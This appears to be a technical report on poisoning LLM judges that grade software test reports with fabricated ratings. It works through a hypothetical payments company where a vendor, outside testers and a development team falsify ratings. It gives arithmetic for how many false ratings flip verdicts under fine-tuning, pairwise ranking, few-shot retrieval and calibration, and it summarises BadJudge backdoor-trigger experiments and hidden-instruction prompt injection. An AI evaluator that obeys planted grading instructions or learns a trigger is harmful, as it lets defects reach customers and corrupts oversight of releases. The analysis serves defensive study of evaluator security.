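# Poisoning LLM evaluators with fabricated ratings of AI-generated test reports

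## LLM evaluators of test reports and the ratings they learn from

A test report describes what someone tested in a piece of software, what happened, and which defects they found. Some software teams now use large language models (LLMs) to write these reports. Because people cannot read the reports as fast as LLMs produce them, these teams use other LLMs, called evaluators, to grade them. Some evaluators work from written instructions alone. Others learn from ratings, which are people's recorded judgments of earlier reports. A rating can be a score, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two reports.

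An evaluator that learns from ratings can also learn from false ones. Poisoning means submitting ratings to influence the evaluator, regardless of what the rater thinks of the report. This can later distort the evaluator's verdicts on reports that nobody has rated.

### What a test report contains

Test report formats differ between companies, but the core fields are fairly stable. *Multi-dimensional Assessment of Crowdsourced Testing Reports via LLMs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers reports from crowdsourced testing, in which a platform sends an app to many outside testers. These reports contain test cases and defect reports. A test case gives the function under test, the preconditions, the environment, the steps and the expected result. A defect report adds a link to the test case that exposed the problem, a defect type and usually a screenshot.

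The paper prints a good and a bad defect report side by side. The good one describes a registration failure in a finance app and includes the Android version, the emulator, numbered steps, the exact error message and a screenshot. The bad one reads "Cannot login system", gives "Android Phone" as the environment and has no screenshot. A developer can follow the steps in the good report but can do almost nothing with the bad one.

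The quality of a test report is separate from the quality of the software, so an excellent report may describe a badly broken app. The two are easy to confuse once a company starts using the report's grade to make decisions about the software.

### Grading one report or comparing two

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define an LLM judge as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item under evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. Its output is a verdict, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In pointwise evaluation the model looks at one report and returns a score or a category. In pairwise evaluation it looks at two and returns the better one. (A listwise evaluator ranks more than two.)

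A release decision calls for pointwise grading, since each build has one report that has to reach some threshold. Pairwise grading suits a company that is choosing between two AI systems to write its reports. The ratings are likewise either scores for single reports or choices between two. A false score misstates the quality of one report, while a single false choice raises one report and lowers the other.

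Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, add the context the model works in: instructions, criteria and, often, graded examples in the prompt. The model can be general-purpose or fine-tuned, meaning trained further on data for the task. Past ratings can therefore reach an evaluator as examples in its prompt or as training data.

### Systems that already grade test reports

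The 2025 system for crowdsourced testing gives each report three scores, one from each of three LLM-based agents.

Textuality covers how well the tester wrote the test cases and defect reports. Language models are bad at fine-grained scores, so the agent breaks the score into yes-or-no checkpoints. "Detailed environment information", worth three points, becomes three checkpoints, one of which is whether details such as the operating system or device are specific. Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, judge every checkpoint independently. When they disagree, GPT-4o reads both sets of reasons and decides. The score is the number of checkpoints passed, out of 32 for a test case and 38 for a defect report.

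The agent measures adequacy as coverage. It turns the requirement document into a tree whose leaves are single functions, matches the test cases to the leaves, and divides the number of covered leaves by the total. If the leaves are login, registration, a mortgage calculator and currency conversion, a report that covers all but the last scores 75%.

The competitiveness score is higher for rarer defects. The agent sorts all the defect reports in a testing task into clusters of similar defects, and each defect's score is a set maximum divided by the number of reports in its cluster. In the paper's example the maximum is 12.5, so a defect that appears in only one report scores 12.5 and a defect in a cluster of sixteen reports scores 0.78.

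Wang and colleagues compared the system's ratings with those of six experts, each with at least five years of industrial testing experience. They used 1,588 test cases and 235 defect reports that 64 crowdworkers wrote for three mobile apps. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Against the average of the six experts, kappa was 0.70 to 0.82 for textuality and 0.89 to 0.97 for adequacy. Against single experts, kappa for textuality ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. The experts needed about nine minutes per report, and Wang and colleagues report that the system was 5 to 90 times faster, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

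The adequacy figure is probably too high, because the experts counted covered functions on the requirement tree that the agent had built, so they also missed any function the agent had overlooked. The paper gives no agreement figure for competitiveness. More important for poisoning, the system contains no model trained on ratings of reports. The researchers prompted commercial models without changing them. Their results make it plausible that a company would give this job to an LLM, but don't show what happens when the grader learns from ratings.

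In a follow-up, *More than a Judge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned the agents' findings into advice for 20 testers, split into two groups of ten. After the first group to receive advice revised its reports on a management system, their mean textuality rose from 82.8 to 91.5 and their mean adequacy from 75.4 to 96.3 (both out of 100). On a shopping app that was new to them, the same testers' first drafts averaged 87.5 for textuality, against 79.0 for the testers who had not yet had advice. Their mean adequacy was slightly lower, 90.0 against 93.4, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute to one tester with very low coverage.

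The same agents gave the advice and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may be a closer fit to their own checklist, as the paper acknowledges. Unsurprisingly, a minority of testers reported pressure to write for the score, which suggests that a bias in an evaluator would affect the reports as well as the grades. The study also doesn't cleanly separate human from AI reports, because 16 of the 17 testers who answered a questionnaire had used other AI tools during the tasks, though most used them only for a few parts.

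*RUM* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate grading system that combines fixed rules with an LLM. The system graded 148 finalists of a Chinese national student contest in software testing within three hours. Rules check items with definite answers, such as naming conventions, empty fields and timestamp formats. The LLM handles questions that need judgment, such as whether a test case is detailed enough for someone else to repeat. Agreement with human graders (kappa) was 0.889 for the total score, compared with 0.824 for rules alone. Average grading time fell from about 21 minutes to 4, and the cost per submission fell from $7.10 to $0.19.

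RUM assesses test reports through the associated test cases and code. Its abstract lists test reports among the things it assesses, but none of its indicators is for the report itself. RUM also agreed poorly with human graders on the adequacy of test cases, which readers of test reports care about. Its kappa was 0.168, lower than the 0.399 for the rules it was meant to improve on.

All three papers come from overlapping teams around Nanjing University, so they are closer to one line of evidence than three. The practice is hard to find elsewhere in the literature. A review by He and colleagues, based on a search in August 2025, covered 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering. Of these, 27 dealt with generated code, one with bug reports, and none with test reports.

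### Poisoning and the things that resemble it

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In label flipping, a narrower case, the adversary can change only the labels. Likewise, a developer who rates reports written by the company's own agent can falsify the ratings but can't change the text of the reports.

Some poisoning shifts an evaluator's grades on all reports, while a backdoor is a learned rule that changes the verdict only when a certain feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a word, a layout or a whole style of writing. A backdoored evaluator can grade reports without the trigger much as before, so a check on ordinary reports may well find nothing wrong.

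Backdoors require more from the attacker, though. NIST points out that the attacker must control the training data and, later, the item that the model judges. With test reports, this means influencing the ratings and then making sure that the trigger appears in the target report. An attacker who writes reports can easily insert the trigger, but one who can only rate them has to use a feature that will appear anyway, such as the name of a component.

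Honest raters often disagree, and their disagreement can look like poisoning. The six experts in the 2025 study had trained together on a common scoring guide, yet the reliability of a single expert's textuality scores was only 0.49 to 0.63. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. The remaining 37 to 51% came from the experts' personal standards and random error. A rating that differs from everyone else's is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, which limits any method of screening ratings.

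Averaging ratings reduces the error from honest disagreement. If one rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.49 and six raters, this gives 0.85, which is what Wang and colleagues observed. The formula assumes that raters err independently, so that harsh and lenient ratings partly cancel out. Fabricated ratings break this assumption because they are all biased in the same direction, so an attacker who adds ten more accounts makes the average worse.

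Ratings can also be careless. Experts tire, and their view of a report depends on which ones they read just before it. A busy developer may press thumbs up on everything to clear the queue. Careless ratings can also be biased in one direction, but the bias doesn't depend on who wrote the report or what the developer stands to gain from it. The evaluator learns less from these ratings than it should, and the remedy is mostly to reduce the raters' workload.

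Hidden instructions are the case most likely to be confused with poisoning, because they are also an attack. A report can contain a sentence telling the evaluator to award the top grade. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the model treats the text as part of its instructions. If this works, it changes the verdict for that report but not the evaluator, which grades the next report normally. A poisoned evaluator, by contrast, can misjudge a report that contains no suspicious text, and deleting the fabricated ratings after training does not undo what the model learned from them.

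### A release gate built on 10,000 ratings

A company that makes a payments app might license an AI agent from an outside vendor to test every build and write a report. The company's developers read and rate the reports, and an evaluator learns to grade reports from 10,000 of these ratings. A build is released if its report's grade reaches a threshold, and otherwise waits for more testing. The company treats a good grade as a sign that the testing was thorough and the remaining defects are tolerable. A grade that is too high lets defects reach customers, and one that is too low delays a sound release.

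At least three parties would gain from a biased evaluator.

The vendor of the report writer wants high grades because the company considers them when deciding whether to renew the licence. The vendor controls the wording of every report its agent writes, so it could put a trigger in any of them. It should not be rating the reports, but its staff may have accounts on the company's system for support work, or may know developers who would rate reports as a favour.

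Suppose the company also buys reports from outside testers, paying for each one the evaluator accepts. Each tester then has a smaller stake that recurs every week. Testers control the text of their own reports and, if they review one another, some of the ratings. Scoring by rarity also gives them a motive to mark down rivals, because under the competitiveness formula a tester loses points each time somebody else reports the same defect.

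A development team that wants its release passed before a deadline might also fabricate ratings. Its members are authorized to rate the reports but don't write them, so they would attack by flipping labels, giving low ratings to reports that hold up their component and high ratings to reports that let it through. Their accounts are genuine and have long histories. Some of them may half believe that the reports are nitpicking, which makes fabricated ratings hard to distinguish from honest ones because logs don't record what a rater believes.

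The motives are inferred from the incentives in the example, and none of the three papers on grading test reports records such an attack. Nobody seems to have tried one in an experiment either. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that poisons an evaluator of test reports, though a single search can miss things. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) is related, but it studies how user feedback can inject knowledge into a language model and doesn't involve test reports. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of LLM judges and reviewed 45 in detail. They describe BadJudge, an attack on judges of other kinds of text, as the first formal study of backdoors in such models. Any estimate of the risk to the payments company has to come from research on judges and ratings of things other than test reports.

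## How ratings enter the evaluator and how many false ones change its verdict

The effect of a false rating depends on how the evaluator uses ratings. The payments company could fine-tune a model on them, fit a statistical model to people's choices between reports, place rated reports in the evaluator's prompt as examples, or use the ratings to correct the evaluator's scores afterwards. For each channel, simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how many false ratings would change a verdict. The company's figures are hypothetical, and the formulas simplify what real models do.

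### Fine-tuning on rated reports

Fine-tuning uses a file of graded examples. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of each example for a judge that scores single texts. The input is an instruction, the response to grade, a reference answer and a rubric, and the output is written feedback and a score. For a test report, the instruction is the request to test a certain build, the response is the report, and the rubric is the company's grading criteria. A thumbs up produces an example without written feedback.

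Training changes the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one record, this loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the submitted rating. Suppose the model cannot tell m reports apart, and people rated g of them good. If the model gives each report a probability q of being rated good, the total loss is −g log q − (m − g) log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = g/m, the share of those reports rated good. So if 30% of the ratings for some kind of report are good, an idealised learner gives the next report of that kind a 30% chance of being rated good.

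The payments company's file holds 9,900 genuine ratings, half of them good. One hundred of these are for reports on the refund module, and only 30 of those are good, because the reports tend to leave out the steps. The refund team then adds 100 false good ratings for reports on its own module. Approval of refund reports rises from 30% to 65% (130 out of 200), while approval over the whole file rises from 50% to 50.5% (5,050 out of 10,000). If the evaluator passes any report with a better than even chance of a good rating, refund reports used to fail and now pass. Forty-one false ratings would have been enough, bringing approval to 71 out of 141.

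One false rating raises the approval of a feature by (1 − p)/(m + 1), where p is the approval before it and m is the number of genuine ratings for reports with the feature. For the refund module, this is 0.7 percentage points. For a feature with four genuine ratings, one of them good, it is 15 points. If no genuine report has the feature, as when an attacker inserts a rare trigger into reports, the false ratings are the only evidence about it, so a frequency matcher would approve it completely after one.

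Real models, however, don't sort reports into separate bins. The evaluator reads the rest of the report, and if missing steps predict bad ratings elsewhere in the file, that association lowers its ratings of the refund reports. A short training run may also end before the model learns the rating frequencies. The estimate can err in the other direction too, because the false approval can spread to other modules whose reports use similar words. The 65% is best read as a reference point. Tong and colleagues found large effects at a poisoning rate of 1%, though for an attacker with full control over the training data.

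The refund team controls less of each record than the "malicious annotator" in *BadJudge*, who sets both the text and the rating but can't decide which records the attack covers. The team sets only the ratings, but it can choose which reports to rate, so it can put all 100 ratings on one module.

The false ratings affect the judge's verdicts for as long as the fine-tuned weights are in use. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantiles, Not Points* that a fine-tuned judge needs a new training run whenever the rubric, the domain or the underlying model changes. But a new run on the same file would teach the judge the false ratings again, even if the underlying model were better. To dilute them enough to bring the approval rate for refund reports back to 50%, the company would need 150 more genuine ratings for that module, at the old approval rate of 30%. Since only about one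 genuine rating in a hundred concerns refunds, it would have to collect roughly 15,000 new ratings, more than it has gathered so far, and then retrain the judge.

### Choices between two reports

If the payments company is choosing between two AI agents, A and B, to write its reports, it shows developers two reports on the same build and asks which is better. The record contains both reports and the developer's choice.

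The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The difference s_A − s_B is then the log-odds of a win for A. With only two competitors, its best estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. A difference of zero means the two are evenly matched. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, ranks models by the same kind of coefficients.

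Suppose A won 40 of 100 genuine comparisons against B. Its log-odds are ln(40/60) = −0.41, so B is ahead. A needs 21 false wins to overtake B. If friends of A's vendor submit 30, the log-odds become ln(70/60) = +0.15, A's estimated chance of winning rises from 40% to 54%, and A gets the contract.

Each added win moves the log-odds by about one divided by the number of wins so far, here 0.025. Reversing one existing choice moves the log-odds more, by 0.041, because it adds a win and removes a loss. Eleven reversals put A ahead by 51 to 49. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes this attack, in which a malicious annotator reverses the choices for selected prompts so that a poor response ranks above a better one.

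False choices also affect predictions for agents that appear in none of them. Suppose a third agent, C, has been compared only with B, and the two are tied. The model estimates how A would do against C from their results against B, so the 30 false wins over B also raise A's predicted win rate over C from 40% to 54%. In a larger tournament with many direct comparisons, the genuine results between A and C would limit this effect.

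Random clicking has a much weaker effect. If 30 bored developers choose at random and split evenly, A has 55 wins and 75 losses, and its log-odds rise from −0.41 to −0.31. Random choices narrow the gap between competitors, but on average they can't change which one is ahead.

To score reports that nobody has compared, the company can train a reward model, a neural network that computes s from the text of a report. For each pair, training lowers −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice. Each pair pushes the difference between the two scores toward the recorded choice with strength 1 − P. The push is 0.1 if the model already gives that choice a 90% chance, and 0.9 if it gives the choice a 10% chance. A false choice usually contradicts what the model has learned from honest ones, so at first it pushes harder than an honest choice does. Only the features that differ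 between the two reports matter, because shared features cancel out.

How long the damage lasts depends on which of the two models the company fits. Bradley–Terry strengths for two vendors are calculated directly from the list of choices, so deleting the false choices and refitting removes their effect. If the false choices stay in the list, 50 further honest comparisons at the old rate bring A and B level again, and more are needed to put B clearly ahead. A reward model, like any other fine-tuned evaluator, stores what it has learned in its weights, so deleting the false choices from the list doesn't by itself remove their effect.

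### Rated examples in the prompt

An evaluator can also use ratings without any change to its weights if its prompt includes rated reports as part of the context C. In the notation of Al Masoud and colleagues, the model computes a score S(y | x, C) for every possible verdict y on a new item x and returns the verdict with the highest score. A false rating changes C, so it can change which verdict scores highest.

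MLflow is an open-source toolkit for building AI applications. In its guide *Judge Alignment*, each human rating is stored with the identifier of the logged output, the name of the evaluator, a value such as "good", and the type and identity of the source. Raters can add a written explanation, which the toolkit's documentation strongly recommends.

A prompt has room for only a few examples, so the system has to choose which to include. The component described in MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* retrieves the five most relevant ones by default. It finds them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

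An attacker can supply more of the five ratings in the prompt when there are fewer honest ratings of similar reports. The payments company has a gift-card module that rarely changes, so reports on it have only two genuine ratings. Assume that gift-card reports resemble one another more than they resemble any other reports. Before the attack, the prompt for a new gift-card report contains those two ratings and three from other modules. If the gift-card team falsely rates three more reports on its module as good, those ratings replace the three from other modules. In general, if similar reports have g genuine ratings (five or fewer) and f false ones, the number of false ratings in the prompt is at least the smaller of f and 5 − g. With five false ratings, the team supplies between three and five of the ratings in the prompt, depending on which reports are closest to the new one.

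Closeness may not be hard to achieve. Reports on successive builds of a module that rarely changes are probably nearly identical, so a rating of yesterday's report will tend to be close to tomorrow's report.

The same effort has almost no effect on a busy module. If 500 genuine ratings exist for similar reports and the team adds five false ones, a prompt contains an average of 5 × 5/505 = 0.05 false ratings, or about one for every twenty prompts.

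An attacker who fills most of the example slots with false ratings still may not control the verdict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) used prompts whose examples had inverted labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative, in tasks including sentiment and hate-speech detection. It concluded that small models cannot adopt the inverted labels. An evaluator whose instructions demand reproduction steps may likewise keep failing a report that has none, whatever the examples suggest. The verdict on a report of middling quality is probably easier to change, since the instructions leave more room for judgment.

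Databricks has published evidence that a handful of honest examples can change a judge, though it was describing its own product. *MemAlign* reports visible improvement after 2 to 10 examples, in tests that mainly used GPT-4.1-mini. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, also writing for Databricks, used about 50 labelled examples to align judges of machine-learning notebooks with human experts. The error fell by 74 to 89% on the three dimensions where the judges had been furthest off. A similar number of false ratings might well mislead a judge, but neither study tested that.

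Besides storing examples, MemAlign uses a language model to distil general guidelines from people's explanations, and it puts all of these guidelines into every prompt. A false explanation from the gift-card team could therefore become a rule for grading reports on every module, which amounts to changing the rubric.

LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes an evaluator that chooses its examples differently. Its prompt includes corrections that people made to its earlier scores, also five by default, picked at random when there are more. Targeting a niche subject then gives the attacker no advantage, because the chance that a prompt contains a false record depends on the share of false records in the whole set. With 100 false records among 10,000, about 5% of prompts contain at least one. But sets of corrections can be small, and with 5 false records among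 40, about half of all prompts do.

MLflow also offers optimizers that use ratings to rewrite the evaluator's instructions. They require at least 10 rated outputs, so a single false rating can be up to a tenth of the evidence they use.

False examples take effect quickly. LangChain says a correction reaches the prompt within a minute or two. They are also the easiest to remove, if the company knows which ones they are. MLflow has a function that removes selected feedback and what the judge derived from it, and Databricks lets users delete or overwrite old records. A false rating can be retrieved until someone removes it, although new honest ratings of similar reports will gradually displace it. Neither process reverses the evaluator's past approvals of releases.

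### Correcting scores with human ratings

Calibration adjusts the evaluator's scores without changing its weights or prompt. The company takes a set of reports, often called anchors, that have both an evaluator score j and a human rating h. It fits a function that estimates h from j, then applies that function to every later score. Subasic and colleagues tried more than a dozen such functions on judges including GPT-5, with ratings on a five-point scale. The better ones cut the typical error by around 30%.

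The simplest function is a mean offset, which averages the differences h − j and adds the result to every score. Suppose the payments company has 200 anchors and attackers inflate 20 of the ratings by three points. The offset rises by 20 × 3/200 = 0.3, or 0.015 per false rating. If the release gate requires a corrected score of 4, builds whose reports would have scored between 3.7 and 4 now get through. On a five-point scale, attackers can inflate a rating by three points only if the report deserves a 1 or a 2, so they have to praise bad reports.

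A median offset uses the middle of the differences instead of their average. If honest ratings give 200 differences, of which 30 are −1, 120 are 0 and 50 are +1, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0. The attack raises the mean to 0.4, but the median stays at 0 because at least 130 of the 200 differences are still at or below 0. The median starts to move only when attackers inflate 50 ratings, a quarter of the set. The amount they add to each rating doesn't affect the median, as long as the difference ends up on the other side of the middle.

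This stability also makes the median ignore some real error. In the example, honest raters were on average 0.1 points more generous than the evaluator, and the median offset doesn't correct for that. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. If the company drops the 20 largest and 20 smallest differences before averaging, the attack can shift the result by 0.125, less than half as much as it shifts the ordinary mean.

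*Aggregating Reputation Feedback* (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009) compares the mean and the median for online hotel ratings by their breakdown point, the share of manipulated ratings that lets an attacker push the result anywhere. The breakdown point is 0 for the mean, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough, and one half for the median. A fixed rating scale partly protects the mean, but adding 17 ratings of 1 still lowers an average of 4.5 over 100 ratings to 4. With the median of 100 ratings, an attacker would have to add 101 in the worst case, according to the paper.

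The median was less secure than that on real data. Garcin and colleagues added top ratings to hotels in four cities until each hotel's rank changed. This took an average of about 2 to 8 ratings, depending on the city, when hotels were ranked by their mean rating, and about 4 to 41 when they were ranked by their median. The median was harder to manipulate in every city, though in Sydney it took only 3.6 ratings on average, compared with 1.9 for the mean.

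Subasic and colleagues found that median scaling performed poorly. Unlike a median offset, it stretches or compresses scores around the evaluator's median score, by a factor computed from sums over all the anchors. A false rating enters those sums at full size, so median scaling lacks the protection a median gives against false ratings.

A more flexible function can work better with honest ratings and still be distorted by false ones. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fits a line, α + βj, where α corrects a judge that is too strict or too lenient and β corrects one that uses too much or too little of the scale. Suppose the 200 anchors contain 40 reports at each evaluator score from 1 to 5, and honest raters agree with the evaluator exactly. If attackers instead rate 20 of the reports that scored 1 as 4s, an ordinary least-squares line becomes 1.2 + 0.7j. A score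 of 1 becomes 1.9, a 3 becomes 3.3 and a 5 becomes 4.7, so the lowest-scoring reports gain the most and the highest-scoring ones lose a little. Morandi suggests treating a slope below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge no longer follows human opinion, so this check would miss the attack, which leaves the slope at 0.7.

Streaming quantile matching, which ranked first in the tests by Subasic and colleagues, replaces each evaluator score with the human rating at the same percentile. With the same 20 false ratings, scores of 1, 2 and 3 all rise by a full point, and a report that scored 3 now passes a gate set at 4. This example is extreme because the honest distributions match exactly, so even one false rating would raise those three scores by a point. But it shows that good performance on honest ratings does not predict behaviour under attack, which Subasic and colleagues did not test.

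Calibration can't single out a report. An offset, a rising line or a quantile map never puts a report with a lower score above one with a higher score. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the rank correlation between judges and people was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A false anchor therefore changes the corrected scores of all reports with similar evaluator scores, regardless of who wrote them or which module they cover.

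This changes if the company fits a separate function for each module. Subasic and colleagues recommend separate functions for different tasks or rubrics to improve accuracy, and Morandi uses 50 to 100 anchors for each combination of judge and rubric. In a set of 50 anchors, five ratings inflated by three points shift the mean offset by 0.3, for that module only. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors, even without an attacker. Morandi's method for small sets pulls each group's line towards the average of all groups. That should weaken an attack on one group, but it also lets false ratings in that group slightly affect the others.

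A correction lasts until the next refit. Refitting takes milliseconds, but a company may not do it often. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 examples worked better than trying to detect when the correction had settled. Morandi found that 100 anchors were enough to reduce a mean offset of 0.71 points to within 0.08, although the judge was synthetic and the reference scores came from GPT-4, not from people. A company that stops this early collects no later honest ratings to dilute the false ones among the first 200.

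### Closed models that the company only prompts

Many companies will use a commercial model through its provider, without access to its weights. If a company only sends prompts, its ratings can't fine-tune the evaluator or train it as a reward model, but they can still enter through prompts and calibration. MLflow's examples attach retrieved ratings and distilled guidelines to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and calibration needs only the model's scores. False choices can also distort a Bradley–Terry ranking of vendors that includes people's choices, but they don't change the evaluator itself.

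False ratings can still reach the model's weights if the company uses the provider's fine-tuning service or if the provider trains the model on its customers' feedback. The second case is close to the one *LLM Hypnosis* studied.

Prompt-only evaluators also tend to use far fewer ratings. With three false ratings, the gift-card team supplied most of the examples in a prompt, while the refund team needed 41 to change a fine-tuned evaluator's verdict. The comparison isn't exact, since a majority of the examples may not determine the verdict. Still, a company shouldn't assume that using a closed model protects it from its own raters.

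### Concentrated and uniform falsification

The refund team put all its false ratings on one kind of report. If it had spread the same 100 ratings at random over the file, about one would have landed on a refund report, and approval of refund reports would have risen from 30% to 31%. To reach 65% this way, the team would have needed 9,900 false ratings, as many as there are genuine ones.

A frequency matcher weighs false ratings against the genuine ratings for the same kind of report, rather than against the whole file. If f false good ratings join m genuine ones with approval rate p, approval rises by f(1 − p)/(m + f). Concentrating the false ratings on one kind of report keeps m small, so the same number of them raises approval more. The table gives the result for features of different frequency, each with 30% approval among genuine ratings.

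| Genuine ratings for reports with the feature | Approval if all 100 false ratings have the feature | Approval if the 100 are spread over the file | False ratings needed to exceed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 31% | 9 |
| 100 | 65% | 31% | 41 |
| 500 | 42% | 31% | 201 |
| 2,000 | 33% | 31% | 801 |

The overall poisoning rate is 1% in both middle columns, so that rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. An auditor also needs to know how many honest ratings exist for the reports an attacker targets.

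Concentrated falsification is also harder to see in the totals. With 10,000 honest ratings, the overall approval rate varies by chance by about half a percentage point (one standard error), which is as much as the refund team's attack moved it. Within the refund module, the standard error is 4.6 points and the shift is 35, so the attack is obvious to anyone who looks there. But it is hard to know where to look, particularly when the targeted feature is a turn of phrase rather than a module.

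Calibration doesn't help much either. If an evaluator is 0.3 points too generous to every report, the company can measure this on a small set of honest ratings and subtract it. But if it is too generous only to refund reports, a single correction for all reports will barely reflect this error, and it will adjust a refund report by the same amount as any other report with the same score.

Not every attacker can concentrate its false ratings. The refund team can, because its module is a small part of the product. But the report writer's vendor has an agent that writes all the reports at the payments company, so ratings that reward the agent's usual style are uniform inflation, and it would take thousands of false ones to matter. The vendor can concentrate its ratings only if the file also contains reports from other writers, or if it changes its agent to add a feature that earlier reports lack.

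## What experiments with poisoned LLM judges have shown

*BadJudge* (Tong et al., ICLR 2025) used real models instead of an idealised learner to test an attack that pairs an added feature with false high ratings. Of the studies Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed in detail, it is the only one that poisons a judge's training data. Its judges graded answers to general questions.

### How Tong and colleagues poisoned a judge

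The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 graded answers from a public data set so that it would score answers from 1 to 5. In the main experiment they poisoned 10% of this data, which would be equivalent to 1,000 of the payments company's 10,000 ratings. Another model, based on Llama 3 8B, stood in for the attacker's product. The researchers trained it to include the trigger in every answer, gave it 80 prompts from a standard benchmark, and had the judge score its answers.

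The experiments used a rare word, a writing style and a type of sentence structure as triggers. Readers can easily spot a rare word, while a style or a sentence structure looks more natural.

The researchers also varied how much of the training data the attacker controls. In "web poisoning", the attacker can publish text that someone may later collect for training but can't choose its score, so the researchers inserted the trigger into answers that already had the top score and left the scores unchanged. The "malicious annotator" can set scores but can't choose the records, so the researchers inserted the trigger into randomly selected answers and gave them all a 5. An attacker with full access can do both. For this case, the researchers inserted the trigger only into answers that had scored below 5 and raised their scores to 5, so that only the trigger could explain the new score.

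The attack success rate is the share of the 80 answers that the judge scored 5. Clean agreement is how often the judge gave answers without the trigger exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini did. Before the attack, clean agreement was 42.5%.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | Rare word | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 55.0% |
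| Web poisoning | Style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Web poisoning | Sentence structure | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
| Malicious annotator | Rare word | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Malicious annotator | Style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Malicious annotator | Sentence structure | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Full access | Rare word | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
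| Full access | Style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full access | Sentence structure | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

### What an annotator achieved

Of these attackers, the malicious annotator is the closest to someone who fabricates ratings. The results of this attack depended heavily on the trigger. With the style trigger, the judge gave a poor product an average of 4.62. With the rare word, the average was 2.96, well below the payments company's threshold of 4, although a quarter of the answers got a 5. The sentence-structure trigger barely worked. With full access, all three triggers raised the average to at least 4.

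Small differences in the table probably mean little. The "before" scores for a given trigger should be nearly the same at every level of access, because the judge has not yet been poisoned, but for the style trigger they range from 1.55 to 2.38. For the sentence-structure trigger they range from 1.38 to 1.77, and that 0.39-point spread is larger than the 0.32 points the annotator gained with the trigger. Tong and colleagues report averaging the main results over three random seeds, but every percentage in their main table corresponds to a whole number of the 80 answers, as it would after a single run. Averaging three runs would usually give a fractional number.

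The frequency arithmetic for fine-tuning does not explain the differences between the three levels. Every poisoned record at every level paired the trigger with a 5, so a judge that only matched frequencies would have learned the same rule each time, but the real judge did not. Under web poisoning, the answers deserved their 5s, so the text already predicted the score and the trigger added little information. This suggests that a judge learns most from false ratings when they contradict the report.

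Contradiction can't explain everything, though. The five scores are equally common in the data set, so about 80% of the annotator's records contradicted the text, compared with 100% under full access. That difference seems small compared with the rare word's rise from 2.96 to 4.90, and the style trigger worked better for the annotator than with full access. Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack gets more severe as access increases. This holds for the averages over the three triggers (1.6, 3.1 and 4.5), but not for every trigger.

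The annotator's most successful attack, which used the style trigger, was also the easiest to notice, because clean agreement fell from 34 of the 80 answers to 19. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, although Tong and colleagues suggest that such drops may be due to variance, and the average change over all their attacks was only −2.6 percentage points. With the rare word as the trigger, clean agreement didn't fall.

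The judge was weak even before it was poisoned. GPT-4o-mini's average score for the attacker's product was about 1.6 to 1.7, and an average of 1.6 is possible only if at least 40% of the scores are 1s. A judge that gave every answer a 1 might therefore have matched GPT-4o-mini about as often as this one did. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge that tracks quality closely would resist a trigger better or learn it just as readily. That matters for the agents that grade crowdsourced test reports, because they agree with experts far more closely than this judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini.

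### Rivals, other models and other places for the trigger

Tong and colleagues also trained the judge to give the lowest score to answers containing the trigger, then had a competitor's product produce the trigger. When the attacker had annotator access, the judge gave a 1 to at least 95% of the competitor's answers. But it had already given 64 to 76% of them a 1, so the average score fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The competitor also had to be running a model that the attacker had tampered with, because otherwise its answers wouldn't contain the trigger. Outside testers who want to lower the scores of a rival's test reports would need a trigger that already appears in those reports.

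Two other open models were about as vulnerable as Mistral. With full access and the rare word, the average rose to 4.81 for a judge based on Qwen 1.5 7B and to 4.69 for one based on Llama 3 8B.

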